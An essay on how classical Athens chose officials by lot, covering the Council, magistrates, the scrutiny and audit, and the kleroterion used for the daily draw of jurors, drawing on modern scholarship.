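# Choosing officials by lot in classical Athens: the allotment machine, the elected exceptions, and the case for and against chance

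## Athens and the posts it had to fill

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens chose most of its public officials by drawing lots. Each year the Athenians drew the 500 members of the Council, which prepared the business of the citizens' Assembly, and most of the magistrates who looked after the markets, the prison, the temples and the public accounts. They also drew jurors on days when the courts sat. They elected their generals and a few other officers. Scholars call this method of random selection from a defined pool of names sortition, allotment or simply the lot.

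Much of what historians know about how Athens filled its posts comes from one short book, *The Athenian Constitution*, traditionally attributed to Aristotle, though some scholars credit a pupil. Its first forty-one chapters cover the history of the city's government, and the remaining twenty-eight describe how it worked in the author's own day, around 330 BC. Modern readers have had the text only since 1891. James Headlam published his pioneering study of the Athenian lot that same year, but had drafted it without the treatise.

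### Citizens, demes and tribes

Athens governed all of Attica, a territory that reached up to seventy kilometres from the city, but most people who lived there had no say in its government. Under a law that the politician Pericles introduced in 451/0 (the Athenian year began in summer, hence the double date), only men whose parents were both of citizen birth had political rights. Women of citizen family had a certain citizen status but, as Blackwell notes in *Athenian Democracy* (2003), no political rights. Slaves and resident foreigners were not citizens.

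A young man entered the citizen body through his deme, the village or city quarter to which his family belonged by descent. When he was eighteen, its members voted under oath on his age, free birth and parentage. If they decided that he was not free, he could appeal to a court, but if the court agreed with them, the city sold him into slavery. Once accepted, he served two years of garrison duty. At thirty he could sit on a jury or hold a magistracy.

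The number of such men is uncertain. Hansen (1980), in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*, worked with about 21,000 adult male citizens for the late fourth century, while Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, thinks the number cannot have been below 30,000. The difference affects any estimate of the share of citizens who held office.

Cleisthenes, the leader whose reforms of 508/7 many historians take as the start of the democracy, organised the demes, usually counted as 139, into ten tribes. He sorted them into thirty groups, ten around the city, ten on the coast and ten inland, and then used the lot to give each tribe one group of each kind. The tribe Antiochis, for instance, had the philosopher Socrates' home deme just outside the city, six demes down near Cape Sounion and three inland ones several kilometres apart. Aristotle thought the purpose was to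 mix people who had not belonged together before. The tribes then served as the units for almost everything else. Each sent fifty men to the Council, and a typical board of magistrates had ten members, one per tribe. Historians generally assume that each deme's quota of Council seats also goes back to Cleisthenes, but, as Hansen points out in *Political Activity and the Organization of Attica in the Fourth Century B.C.* (1983), all the quotas on record date from after 403, more than a century after his reforms.

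### Assembly, Council and courts

The Assembly decided on war, treaties, money, festivals and even ferry boats, and any adult male citizen could attend and speak. It met four times in each tenth of the year on a hill called the Pnyx and voted mostly by show of hands. Some questions required a ballot and a quorum of 6,000. Blackwell estimates that a man from the far end of Attica might face a round trip of fifty or sixty miles, so those who came must often have lived nearby. After 403 the city had to start paying citizens to attend, because too few came without pay.

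The Assembly could vote only on matters that the Council had already considered and placed on the agenda. The Council met every day except holidays, and it also supervised the building of warships, inspected public works and watched over the magistrates who handled money. The fifty men from each tribe served as its standing committee for a tenth of the year, in an order fixed by lot, and every day they drew a new chairman from among themselves. The chairman held the keys to the treasuries and the public seal for one night and one day, and no man could hold the post twice. None of this required a political career. In Plato's version of his defence speech, Socrates says that he served on the Council, yet claims that he never went into politics.

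The courts had no professional judges. Aristotle puts the number of jurors in the fifth century at 6,000, and the city filled each day's panels from them. In the fourth century, a private dispute went before 201 jurors, or 401 if more than a thousand drachmas were at stake. Most public cases went before about 500, and the most serious before 1,500. Jurors also made the final decision on whether an official was fit to take office and whether he had behaved honestly in it. Aristotle reports the opinion that the masses owed their power above all to the courts, because control of the verdicts gave them control of the constitution.

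### How many magistrates?

The magistrates ranked below these large bodies. Each had a fixed task and usually served on a board with one member from each tribe. The Eleven ran the prison. Five commissioners maintained the roads with public slaves. Ten inspectors checked weights and measures, and thirty-five men monitored the price of grain, flour and bread. Another ten stopped sewage collectors from dumping near the walls and enforced a limit of two drachmas on the hire of a flute-girl. If several customers wanted the same girl, these officials drew lots among them.

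Aristotle gives the only ancient figure for the total number of magistrates. In a passage about how fifth-century Athens supported its people out of imperial tribute, he lists some 700 at home and some 700 abroad. Editors suspect that a copyist wrote the first number twice, in which case the overseas figure is lost. The home figure has also been doubted. The historian A. H. M. Jones added up the posts that Aristotle describes in later chapters, got about 350, and called 700 statistically impossible.

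Hansen tried to defend the number. The count depends on who qualifies as a magistrate, and Hansen based his definition on a law that the orator Aeschines paraphrased in court. On Hansen's reading, a magistrate was a citizen over thirty, elected or drawn by lot, who passed an examination before taking office (the scrutiny), served for more than thirty days, and submitted to another examination afterwards (the audit). This definition excludes priests, envoys, heralds and arbitrators. Under it, Aristotle's chapters yield 322 to 329 magistrates, close to Jones's count. Speeches and inscriptions mention at least 90 and perhaps 129 more whom Aristotle left out, including the ten men in charge of the naval dockyards, which brings the total to between 412 and 458. Hansen then added 100 to 200 officials for state sanctuaries whose administrators have left no record, and concluded that a total of 600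 to 700 was likely.

This is stronger evidence against Jones's 350 than for 700. At most 458 of the posts are directly attested, and Hansen's own ranges add up to between 512 and 658, so the higher totals require further boards for which no evidence survives. Such boards probably existed. Until an inscription was published in 1963, for example, scholars could not be confident that the overseers of the mint formed a regular board. Aristotle's 700 also belongs to the fifth century, while nearly all of Hansen's evidence comes from the fourth, though Jones and Hansen agree that the offices abolished in between roughly balance those created.

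Hansen counted about 1,200 posts a year, including the 500 councillors. If Athens had 21,000 citizens, that was more than 5 per cent of them and about 8 per cent of those old enough to serve; if it had 30,000, it was 4 per cent of all citizens. Most offices could be held only once, so the city had to keep finding new men to fill them. Most of the posts were part-time. The archons, the nine senior magistrates, must have worked almost daily, while a temple overseer might have been busy for only a few days a year.

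### From booty to public office

Greeks drew lots for centuries before any city is known to have filled an office that way. Malkin and Blok (2024), in *Greeks Drawing Lots*, trace the practice back to Homer. Brothers divided their father's estate into agreed shares and drew for them, settlers drew for plots of land in a new colony, soldiers drew for booty, and guests at a sacrifice drew for portions of meat. In the *Odyssey* the crews of twelve ships divide a catch of wild goats by lot, nine to a ship. They could have counted out nine goats for each crew without a lot, but some goats were fatter than others, and on Malkin's reading the lot meant that nobody could resent the man who shared them out.

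Scholars disagree about how large a part the gods played in drawing lots. Demont stresses the religious side, noting that the Greeks at Troy pray before shaking a champion's lot out of a helmet, and that as late as 352/1 the Athenians consulted the oracle at Delphi by an elaborate procedure involving sealed alternatives in a gold and a silver jar. Malkin and Blok accept that lot oracles existed but regard them as a separate practice. They argue that in most draws the gods presided without deciding the result. Their best example is the draw in which Zeus, Poseidon and Hades divided sky, sea and underworld, since the three were gods themselves and can hardly have been trying to discover divine will.

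Nobody seems to have objected to any of these uses, but people argued about drawing lots for public office for as long as the practice lasted. Office was an honour and gave a man authority over his fellow citizens, and cities had traditionally awarded it for birth, wealth or merit. A draw treats everyone in the pool as equally suitable, so the argument was largely about who belonged in the pool.

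The earliest known use of the lot to choose officials in Greece was in Athens. Shortly after 594, by Malkin and Blok's dating, the lawgiver Solon had each of the four tribes of that time choose ten candidates, only from the wealthier classes, and the nine archons were then drawn by lot from these forty. Solon also had the Treasurers of Athena chosen by lot. Malkin and Blok think the Athenians stopped using the lot for archons within a few years and went back to election alone.

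Even that much is open to doubt. Aristotle seems to contradict it in another work, the *Politics*. Demont warns that later Athenians liked to credit Solon with reforms of their own time, although he finds a draw among well-born candidates plausible. Aristotle could certainly make such a mistake. He credits Draco, the lawgiver before Solon, with a Council of 401 chosen by lot. *Aaron Gebler*, Blok's (2025) review of Gebler's monograph on Greek lots, assigns the chapter containing that claim to the fourth century. Blok and Gebler also disagree about Solon's system, and Blok grants that the evidence allows for disagreement.

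The evidence is firmer from 487, when the Athenians again drew their archons by lot, tribe by tribe, from 500 candidates whom the demes had selected. Cleisthenes' lottery twenty years earlier had mixed up the citizen body but had not changed how officials were chosen, as Malkin and Blok stress in *Drawing Lots* (2024). The new pool was larger than Solon's but still limited to the two richest of the four property classes, and Malkin and Blok see the reform as a way to reduce rivalry within the elite.

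Athens greatly expanded its use of the lot after 462. Ephialtes, a popular leader, took most of the powers of the Areopagus, a council of former archons who sat for life, and divided them among the Council of 500, the Assembly and the courts. Malkin and Blok date the regular selection of councillors and jurors by lot to this reform. Afterwards the Athenians gradually began to draw officials from the citizens at large. In 457/6 they opened the archonship to the third property class. Pericles introduced pay for jurors.

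Some contemporary support comes from an inscribed decree that Attic Inscriptions Online, in *Athenian regulations for Erythrai*, tentatively dates to 454–450. In it, the Athenians imposed a constitution on the subject city of Erythrai, on the coast of what is now Turkey. The constitution included a Council of 120 men chosen by lot, none under thirty and none serving twice within four years. The Athenians were by then requiring selection by lot abroad, which suggests that it was already routine at home.

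Oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411 and again in 404. The oligarchs of 411 still chose officials by lot, but only from a few thousand well-off men. Democrats restored the old system in 403, and it lasted until 322, when Macedon defeated Athens in war and ended its democracy. Democracy returned in 307, but historians conventionally end the classical period of Athenian self-rule in 322.

It is harder to say why the Athenians took these steps than when. No surviving ancient text explains how any city came to choose its officials by lot or why it thought this a good idea. The only surviving recommendation is a few lines in the historian Herodotus, where a speaker in an invented debate praises the rule of the people because it fills offices by lot, holds officials to account and deliberates in public. Critics wrote far more, and Plato introduces the practice in the *Republic* as something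 that happens after the poor have killed or exiled their opponents. Inscriptions and the remains of the allotment machines are free of that bias, but they show how the Athenians drew lots, not what they hoped to gain. No full-length study of Greek lot-drawing appeared before 2024, and Blok presents her own account of how the practice spread as conjecture.

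## The pool, the term and the audit: how the Council and magistracies were filled

In about 330 BC, a farmer from Acharnae, a large deme north of Athens, could enter the draws for the Council and several hundred other posts once he turned thirty. If he was chosen, his fellow citizens would question him about his family and military service before he took office and audit his accounts when he left. The draw was a small part of this process, and how much it decided depended on who else had entered.

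### Age, property and reputation

The evidence for the minimum age of thirty is limited. Hansen found only one ancient writer, Xenophon, who states it outright for councillors. In his recollections of Socrates, the oligarch Charicles forbids Socrates to talk with anyone under thirty, because such men are too young for the Council. The scene takes place under the oligarchy of 404/3, but the constitution that Athens imposed on Erythrai had the same limit. For the other offices, Hansen argued from the small name tickets (*pinakia*) that men handed in for the draw. A speech by the orator Demosthenes shows that a man used the same ticket for the Council and for other posts. If men in their twenties had been eligible for some posts and not for others, officials would have needed to stamp their tickets differently, and the surviving bronze tickets have no such difference. Rhodes (1968), in *The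 Athenian Boule*, a study of the Council, knew of no evidence that Athens ever enforced an upper age limit.

The law restricted offices by property class, but in practice the restrictions hardly mattered. Solon had divided citizens by the yearly produce of their own land into those with at least 500 measures, those with 300, those with 200, and everyone else. Members of this lowest class, the thetes, could not hold any office. The Athenians never repealed the rule, but by the late fourth century it was a formality. Aristotle remarks that when an official asked a candidate his class, nobody would think of answering that he was a thes. The ten treasurers of Athena, who took charge of the goddess's statue, the temple ornaments and the money, legally had to come from the 500-measure class, yet the man chosen by lot held the post "even though he be quite a poor man". Pritchard (2014), in *The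 Public Payment of Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens*, cites evidence that poor men also served as market commissioners, as city commissioners and as King, the archon in charge of the ancestral sacrifices.

Rhodes reads the old ban differently. He concedes that a law nobody observed is weak evidence, but thinks a self-conscious democracy would have repealed it if many poor men had been eager to serve. That does not follow, because poor men had no reason to campaign against a rule that did not stop them.

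A man could also disqualify himself by his conduct. Prostitution barred him from every part of public life, and soldiers who had stayed in Athens to serve under the oligarchs of 411 could not sit on the Council. Rhodes thinks that the offences which cost a man the right to speak in the Assembly probably kept him off the Council too. These included mistreating his parents, deserting from the army, throwing away his shield and squandering his inheritance. The rules were enforced only if somebody invoked them. Timarchus had already had a long public career when the orator Aeschines prosecuted him for having been a prostitute, and Rhodes concludes that a man without alert enemies might be able to ignore his disqualifications.

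### Volunteers, conscripts and nominees

It is unclear whether a citizen had to put himself forward. According to late Greek dictionaries, the Athenians drew their officials from the deme registers, which would have made every eligible man a candidate whether he liked it or not. Hansen dismisses this as a guess based on the register's Greek name, which happens to look as if it meant a list for allotting offices. Rhodes thought there was little evidence for volunteering, but he did not think the dictionaries proved automatic candidacy either.

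The best evidence for volunteering comes from Isocrates, a wealthy teacher of rhetoric. In a passage that Hansen (2014) quotes for another purpose in *Misthos for Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens?*, Isocrates includes a place in the allotment of offices among the things he does not ask of the city. If he could abstain by not asking, other men must have asked. Politicians' careers also suggest volunteering. Demosthenes sat on the Council in 347/6, the year Athens made peace with Philip of Macedon, and the popular leader Cleon was possibly a member during the debates of 427 over how to punish the rebel city of Mytilene. Rhodes infers that such men chose their year and, unless someone tampered with the draw, either were lucky or had little competition. Pritchard writes of men who came forward for selection, as does Taylor (2007) in *From the Whole Citizen Body?*, a study of who held elected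 and allotted offices. Volunteering is the likelier view, though no known text describes how a man entered his name.

Choosing by lot has quite different effects depending on who is in the pool. At one time or another, Athens drew from everyone in a category, from volunteers, and from a preselected list.

Every citizen had to serve as an arbitrator in his sixtieth year, and the arbitrators heard most private disputes before they reached a court. A man who refused lost his civil rights, unless he was abroad or held another office that year. The Athenians used the lot only to assign cases to arbitrators, so that neither the litigants nor the officials could choose who heard a case. If a city instead drew a few hundred officials by lot from all its citizens and made them serve, they would be close to a cross-section of the people, including those who would rather not have served.

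A lot drawn among volunteers gives an equal chance only to those who want the post. The officials then resemble the volunteers, who may be richer or more ambitious than their neighbours, or live nearer the city, and a fair draw cannot correct for that. Where there are no more volunteers than places, the draw has no effect, because every volunteer gets a place.

In a draw from a preselected list, most of the power lies with the people who make the list. Under Solon's system for choosing archons, a man nominated by his tribe had a nine in forty chance of taking office, and everyone else had none. The lot prevented the tribes only from deciding which of their nominees took office.

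In Aristotle's time each tribe still put up ten candidates for the archonship, as under Solon, but it now chose those ten by lot, and a second draw then picked one of them. The two draws together gave each candidate the same chance as a single draw would have. If a tribe started with *n* candidates, each had a 10/*n* chance of reaching the second draw and then a 1/10 chance of winning it, or 1/*n* overall. The nine archons and their secretary made ten posts, one for each tribe.

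### Seats for tribes and demes

Most boards also took one man from each tribe. Our farmer belonged to the tribe Oeneis, so he competed only against other men of Oeneis when he entered the draw for the treasurers of Athena or the market commissioners. The draw for these posts was held in the sanctuary of Theseus. The city had once divided some of them among the demes, but the demes began selling them, and by Aristotle's day the city still divided only Council seats and dockyard guard posts this way.

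Each tribe's fifty Council seats were shared among its demes roughly in proportion to their size. Rhodes worked this out from the lists of names that a tribe's councillors set up on stone, most of them from the fourth century and later. Acharnae had 22 of the fifty seats in the tribe Oeneis. In another tribe, Erechtheis, the tiny demes Pambotadai and Sybridai seem to have taken turns at a single seat. The figures were fairly stable, though Kydathenaion, a deme inside the city walls, went from twelve councillors to eleven and back within the fourth century.

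Some demes could not fill their seats. The two complete lists from the tribe Aegeis seem to have had only 49 names each. One list from Acamantis apparently has nobody from several of the small demes and extra men from the larger ones, who presumably filled the gaps. The only fifth-century list, which Erechtheis set up in 408/7, has more than one vacancy, but that was near the end of a long and costly war. A volunteer from a small deme may therefore often have had no competitors, in which case the lot would have made little difference to him.

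The Athenians also chose deputies, who stepped in if a councillor died or failed his examination. The comic playwright Plato (not the philosopher) joked that the deputy of Hyperbolus, a politician with a bad reputation, was certain to get a seat. The joke implies that each deputy stood behind a particular member. If every councillor had one, Athens needed a thousand willing men each year, and Rhodes doubts that it could find them. He suggests that a deme may have named deputies only when it had more candidates than seats, and that one man may have served as deputy for the whole deme.

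Nobody knows exactly how officials drew the councillors. Aristotle and Thucydides both refer to the Council that the oligarchs expelled in 411 as the one chosen by the bean, which suggests that men drew beans at that time. The shared ticket that Demosthenes mentions makes it likely that fourth-century officials used the allotment machines known from the courts. But unlike a draw for the courts, a draw for the Council had to give each of about 139 demes the right number of seats, and no ancient author explains how this worked. Scholars also cannot tell whether the demes held their own draws at home or sent their candidates to the city. Rhodes thinks that the demes always had some part in choosing councillors. He points out that no direct evidence for the method survives from before 412, and that the demes may at first have elected their councillors.

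### The scrutiny

A man chosen by lot had to pass a scrutiny (*dokimasia*) before he could take office. Elected officials had to pass it too. Most magistrates went before a court, and the outgoing Council examined the next year's councillors. The nine archons had to satisfy both the Council and a court.

Aristotle lists the questions that examiners asked the archons. They asked each man who his parents and both grandfathers were, and which demes his father and his mother's father came from. They asked whether he had an ancestral Apollo, a household Zeus and a family tomb, and where the shrines and tomb were. They also asked whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had gone on the military expeditions required of him. He called witnesses to confirm his answers. The examiner then asked whether anyone wished to accuse him. If someone did, both men spoke before the vote.

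When no accuser came forward, a single member used to cast a vote as a formality. By the 320s everyone had to vote, in case a dishonest candidate had got rid of his accusers beforehand. A man whom the Council rejected could appeal to a court. If he passed, he stood on a stone that held pieces of the sacrificial victims and swore to govern justly and by the laws, to take no gifts on account of his office, and to dedicate a golden statue if he did. He then went up to the Acropolis and swore again.

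The questions at the scrutiny tested whether a candidate was a citizen on both sides of his family and had behaved as one, not whether he could do the work. Rhodes suspects that loyalty and the right opinions often counted for more than the legal requirements. Crochetière's *Democracy and the Lot* (2013) goes further, treating the scrutiny mainly as a way to keep oligarchs out. It argues that because a lot takes no account of a man's character, the Athenians had to control who entered the pool, and that they came to define citizenship more narrowly for the same reason. Pericles' citizenship law did follow the great expansion of the lot by about ten years, but the link is inferred from the order of events, and a city that gave its citizens pay and other privileges had further reasons to limit their number.

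Because the scrutiny came after the draw, the examiners had to look into the lives of only the men picked by lot, perhaps 1,200 a year and some deputies, rather than every candidate. The drawback was that an unsuitable man could win a place, and it then took an accuser or a hostile vote to remove him.

### A tribe in charge for five weeks

If our farmer won one of Acharnae's Council seats and passed his scrutiny, he took an oath of loyalty and joined in the sacrifices that opened the year. He wore a myrtle crown as a badge of office, had a seat of honour in the theatre, and did no military service that year.

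The Council also used the lot to decide the order in which the tribes served as its standing committee. According to Aristotle, the first four tribes served for 36 days each and the last six for 35, making up the 354 days of a lunar year. Rhodes explains that the councillors drew each tribe shortly before its term began, rather than settling the whole order at the start. There were nine draws a year, and everyone knew which tribe was next only in the ninth term, so a politician could not plan months ahead to bring a proposal forward under a friendly committee.

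The Athenians may have skipped these draws in one year, 408/7. Historians know which tribes held the fifth, seventh, eighth and ninth terms. Those tribes were numbers six, four, three and two in the official order, as if the Athenians had gone through the list backwards. A random order would put those four tribes in those four places about once in 5,000 years. Rhodes allows that it could be chance, but thinks it likely that the city tried a different system that year.

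The day's president had to stay with the keys and the public seal in the Tholos, a round building next to the Council chamber, for his whole night and day in office. A third of his colleagues, whom he chose, stayed with him. In 352/1 the president sealed the two jars used to consult the oracle at Delphi.

In the fifth century the president also chaired the Council or the Assembly if it met on his day, though his colleagues on the committee had a say whenever a difficulty arose. By 378/7 the city had given the job of chairing to a board of nine. On the day of a meeting the president drew by lot one man from each of the nine tribes not in charge, then drew one of the nine to preside. Scholars disagree about whether the aim was to weaken the committee or to share out its work. Rhodes thinks it was to share out the work, and connects the change with the naval league that Athens founded at about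 that time, which brought more business to the Council and the Assembly.

No man could be president twice, so 35 or 36 of a tribe's fifty men held the office during its term, or 70 to 72 per cent of councillors. The farmer therefore had a better than two in three chance of being, for one day, the nearest thing Athens had to a head of state.

### How many men the rules used up

A citizen could sit on the Council twice and hold any other civil office once. Only the military posts had no limit. The Council therefore needed many new men for a city of this size, between 250 and 500 a year depending on how many councillors served twice.

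The ban on a second presidency narrows that range. An ordinary year had 354 days, so it needed 354 men who had never been president. If every councillor had served twice, only 250 newcomers would have entered the Council each year, too few to fill the presidency. Over the long run, therefore, at least 354 of the 500 councillors must have been serving for the first time, and at most 146 for the second. The surviving inscriptions are consistent with this, though most of the lists are lost. Rhodes could cite no more than seventeen men from the whole fourth century who are thought to have served twice.

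How many men were available? Hansen's figure of 8 per cent of eligible citizens in office each year implies roughly 15,000 men over thirty. If there were 21,000 adult citizens altogether, the other 6,000 were between 18 and 29, or about 500 for each year of age. Slightly fewer than 500 men would then have turned thirty each year. On the same proportions, the higher total of 30,000 citizens that Demont prefers gives about 700. Either way the Council took a remarkable share of them:

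| Adult male citizens | Men turning thirty each year (approximate) | Share who would have to sit on the Council at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 500 | 70 to 100 per cent |
| 30,000 | 700 | 50 to 70 per cent |

Most men did not join the Council at thirty, and some died before they were selected. *The Population of Athens in the Fifth and Fourth Centuries* therefore compares the need for new councillors with the number of men who reached forty each year, assuming that forty was the average age at selection. Using this older age makes the shortage worse.

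These sums are rough because they assume a stable population and rules that everyone obeyed. Still, it is hard to believe that nearly every Athenian who lived long enough sat on the Council, since some men were disqualified and others, like Isocrates, preferred to stay out of the draws. The figure of 21,000 citizens therefore looks too low, unless the rules were applied more loosely than the sources indicate. The city also clearly could not have excluded the thetes, the men with the smallest holdings or no land. They must have been numerous, and without them there were too few men to fill the seats.

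Rhodes reached a similar conclusion from the rules alone. He thinks the Athenians allowed a second term on the Council because they had trouble finding 500 new men each year, and that there cannot have been much competition for places. Before the Peloponnesian War, when there were more citizens, they may have been able to insist on a single term. In the fourth century, a willing man who lived to a reasonable age would almost always sit on the Council at some point, and the draw mostly decided when.

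The other posts added to the demand. If Hansen's total of 1,200 posts a year is right, there were about two in a lifetime for every citizen who reached thirty. They were not spread evenly, since the limit applied to each office separately. A man who enjoyed public life could serve as a market commissioner, then as an auditor, then on a temple board. Hansen thinks a small group of active citizens may have held many posts by entering the draw every other year.

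### Who could afford to serve

In the 320s a councillor received five obols a day, or six (one drachma) while his tribe was in charge. A man could get a drachma for attending an ordinary Assembly meeting and a drachma and a half for the main one. Even an unskilled labourer could earn more than five obols a day. A farmer from Acharnae would therefore have lost money by attending the Council's daily meetings, and he lived some hours' walk away.

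Rhodes tried to test the expectation that richer men volunteered more often. He searched a list of 248 councillors, probably from 336/5, for trierarchs, men wealthy enough for the city to make them pay for the running of a warship. In the years before 340 about 4 per cent of citizens were liable for this duty, so a fair sample of 248 men should include about ten of them. Rhodes found five probable trierarchs and another four to six men from trierarchic families. That is close to the expected number, but historians know the names of only some of the trierarchs, so the true figure was probably higher. Thirteen of the 248 had names that nobody had found in Attica before, which shows that obscure men got in, though not that they were poor. An earlier scholar, Johannes Sundwall, had concluded that the very rich held nearly twice their share of seats. Rhodes thought Sundwall's methods haphazard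 and accepted only some bias towards the rich.

Historians disagree about whether ordinary magistrates were paid after the democracy was restored in 403. The city had paid them in the late fifth century, until the oligarchs stopped the payments. Hansen holds that the restored democracy never resumed them, except for the archons, the officials who served overseas and a few others. Pritchard holds that it resumed them straight after 403. He estimates that more than a third of the magistracies were full-time jobs. Poor men held some of them, and a man who lived by his work could not give it up for a year without compensation. Pritchard argues that this compensation must have come from the state, because the Athenians punished officials who took money for themselves.

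Hansen replies that officials had other sources of income that the people knew about and tolerated. Some were legal, such as a share of the meat from public sacrifices, but others were not. One speaker complains that certain officials, probably those in charge of the dockyards, wanted money before they would hand over a ship's equipment. Hansen also quotes the orator Hyperides, who tells a jury that it lets generals and politicians make large profits that the laws do not allow, as long as they do not use them against the city's interests.

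Much of the dispute over magistrates' pay depends on the short chapter in which Aristotle lists the people who received it. He includes the archons, at four obols a day for food, and the archon for Salamis, at a drachma, but not hundreds of other magistrates. Pritchard objects that Hansen treats Aristotle as reliable here, while arguing elsewhere that Aristotle left out half the magistrates. The criticism is fair, but in a list detailed enough to include the archon for Salamis, Aristotle is less likely to have overlooked payments to several hundred people than he was to overlook a minor temple board elsewhere. Hansen estimates that those payments would have cost some 40 talents a year, nearly as much as pay for the Assembly. Hansen's reading of the text seems stronger, but Pritchard's question about how a poor man could manage a full-time post is still a good one, and sacrificial meat is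 only a partial answer to it.

### Votes on conduct, and the audit

A magistrate could be removed during his year in office. At the main Assembly meeting in each tenth of the year, the citizens voted on whether the magistrates were doing their duty, and anyone with a complaint could raise it. According to Aristotle, a general who lost this vote went before a court, which either convicted him and fixed a punishment or acquitted him and let him return to his command. Between these votes, any citizen could report a magistrate to the Council for breaking the law. Ten councillors, chosen by lot, also checked the magistrates' accounts in every tenth of the year.

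The main examination came at the end of the term, when each magistrate handed his accounts to ten auditors, also chosen by lot, who brought him before a court of 501 jurors. If the jurors found that he had embezzled money or taken bribes, he paid ten times the amount. For the lesser charge of unfair dealing, he paid only the sum the court assessed, but it doubled if he had not paid by the ninth of the year's ten divisions. A man who could not pay became a public debtor and lost his rights as a citizen.

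Pritchard stresses that the audit worked even when a magistrate had no rich enemies. Most prosecutions of politicians came from personal opponents who could afford lessons in public speaking, but the auditors checked every set of accounts and had ten public prosecutors to speak for them. Poor magistrates were therefore also at risk, and Pritchard cites several whom the courts convicted.

For three days after a magistrate was cleared in court, an examiner sat during market hours by the statue of his tribe's legendary hero, and anyone could bring him a private or public complaint against the former magistrate. The complainant wrote both their names, the offence and the penalty he thought suitable on a whitened tablet. If the examiner was convinced, he passed a private complaint to the judges who handled his tribe's cases and a public one to the six junior archons, who could take the accounts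 back to court.

The audit sometimes worked badly. Hansen cites an inscription that records debts which the dockyard officials had collected from their predecessors. Some of the debts dated from 378/7, but the city did not get the money back until the late 340s. One treasurer had owed 16,600 drachmas, about fifty years' pay for a councillor. As far as Hansen can see, the debtors repaid only what they owed, with no interest and no tenfold fine. Pritchard, however, notes that a court convicted one magistrate for a short delay in returning public funds. Prosecutors and juries could evidently be harsh when a case reached them, but some officials kept public money for decades before they had to repay it.

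The Athenians tried to withhold rewards until the audit was over. Aeschines says that votes of thanks to serving officials had made it awkward to convict them later, so the city passed a law against crowning a man before his audit. Politicians got round the law by proposing crowns that would take effect once the official had passed. In the 330s Ctesiphon forgot to include this condition when he proposed a crown for Demosthenes, and Aeschines prosecuted him and lost. By the 320s the people also could not vote the Council its customary gold crown until its year was over.

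Once he had cleared his audit, our farmer could return to Acharnae. He could enter the draw for any magistracy he had not yet held, and he could sit on the Council one more time.

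## The kleroterion and the daily draw of jurors

A citizen could sit on the Council only twice, but he could judge cases for life. Lanni (2026), in *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*, points out that jurors, unlike councillors and magistrates, never faced an audit. The Athenians put their safeguards into the selection instead. By about 330 BC they chose each day's jurors that morning, through a series of draws that Aristotle describes step by step. They relied mainly on the kleroterion, an allotment machine with columns of slots for name tickets and a tube of black and white cubes.

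### The panel and its tickets

Only members of a yearly panel of 6,000 could enter the daily draw. Debtors to the state and men who had lost their civil rights could not join the panel. If someone informed on an unqualified man who had joined, the jurors set his penalty, and if they fined him, he stayed in prison until he paid. *Archaeological Finds Associated with the Lawcourts*, from the Center for Hellenic Studies, treats the method of choosing the 6,000 as unknown, while Lanni thinks the city drew them by lot, probably from volunteers.

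Membership gave a man the right to serve but no duty to do so, and he could choose whether to come on any day the courts sat. By Hansen's estimate, which Lanni uses, the courts needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors on 175 to 225 days a year, so the average member must have served on 44 to 75 of them. Avilés and Mirhady think the courts sat on fewer than 150 days. As O'Connell (2020) explains, they argue that the higher figures imply an impossible number of trials for so small a population.

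Jurors earned only three obols a day, a rate that the Athenians set in 425 and had not raised a century later, although the ordinary daily wage had risen from six obols to between nine and fifteen. Lanni doubts that money was the main attraction and argues that ordinary men enjoyed judging the rich and powerful. The city seems never to have run short of jurors. J. H. Kroll, who catalogued the surviving tickets, took their frequent reuse as a sign that men competed for places on the panel.

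Each member had a ticket with his name, his deme and a letter from alpha to kappa. The letter showed which of the ten roughly equal sections of his tribe he belonged to. The tickets Aristotle knew were boxwood, but earlier ones were bronze, and many of these survive because their owners were buried with them.

*Two Dikastic Pinakia* (Kroll 2021) explains how the city tried to stop jurors from passing their tickets on. In the 360s officials stamped each ticket with the juror's section letter, the design of a three-obol coin and a gorgon's head. The coin design certified that he was one of the year's 6,000 jurors, while the gorgon's head certified only that he was a citizen and could use the ticket in the yearly draws for public office. The engraver then cut the juror's name and punched holes at the ends of the strokes so that nobody could rub it out and replace it.

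At least one juror's ticket passed to another man. It is bronze, nearly eleven centimetres long, and first belonged to Meidon of the deme Myrrhinous, who came from a prominent family, and then to Pistokles, an otherwise unknown man from the same deme. The second engraver reused as many of the old holes as he could in the new name. Kroll infers from the stamps that the ticket changed hands within a single year and without official permission. Men who did this usually sold their tickets, but Kroll suspects that Meidon gave his to an elderly acquaintance who could use the three obols of jury pay. Pistokles still owned the ticket when he died soon afterwards. The random draw could not reveal such a transfer, so catching one depended on somebody at the entrance knowing the men by sight.

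### Earlier ways of filling the benches

In the fifth century jurors queued outside a court, and officials let them in until the benches were full. Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, uses jokes in Athenian comedy to reconstruct how this system changed. The chorus of Aristophanes' *Wasps*, first performed in 422, are old comrades-in-arms who go to court together. Carawan thinks such men belonged to one court for long periods, which made them easy to find for anyone who wanted to bribe them.

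By 388 the city was using the letters. In Aristophanes' *Wealth* a slave tells an old man that his letter has come up for the Court of the Coffin and asks why he is not on his way. Evidently a whole section then went to the same court. The slave also remarks that men who often serve are keen to have their names down under many letters. Carawan takes this to mean that some jurors had obtained extra tickets and used whichever letter suited them on the day.

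The system that Aristotle describes replaced these arrangements around 340. According to *Boegehold et al., Lawcourts at Athens* (1997), a review of the standard work on the court buildings, the book's main author, Alan Boegehold, sees the changes as technical refinements that left the basic principles of the courts alone.

### The morning of a trial

Suppose three courts of 500 men were due to sit, and our farmer, whose ticket had the letter gamma, had walked in from Acharnae to try for a place. Each of the ten tribes had its own entrance to the courts. At the entrance for his tribe, Oeneis, he found ten chests marked alpha to kappa and two allotment machines. One of the nine archons ran the draw there, and the other eight and their secretary ran the draws for the other nine tribes.

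The courts had letters too, starting at lambda, the eleventh letter, so the three courts were lambda, mu and nu. One of the six junior archons had already drawn lots to decide which building got which letter, and an attendant had put the letters up. A man who wanted to get into a particular building could not know the evening before which letter he would need.

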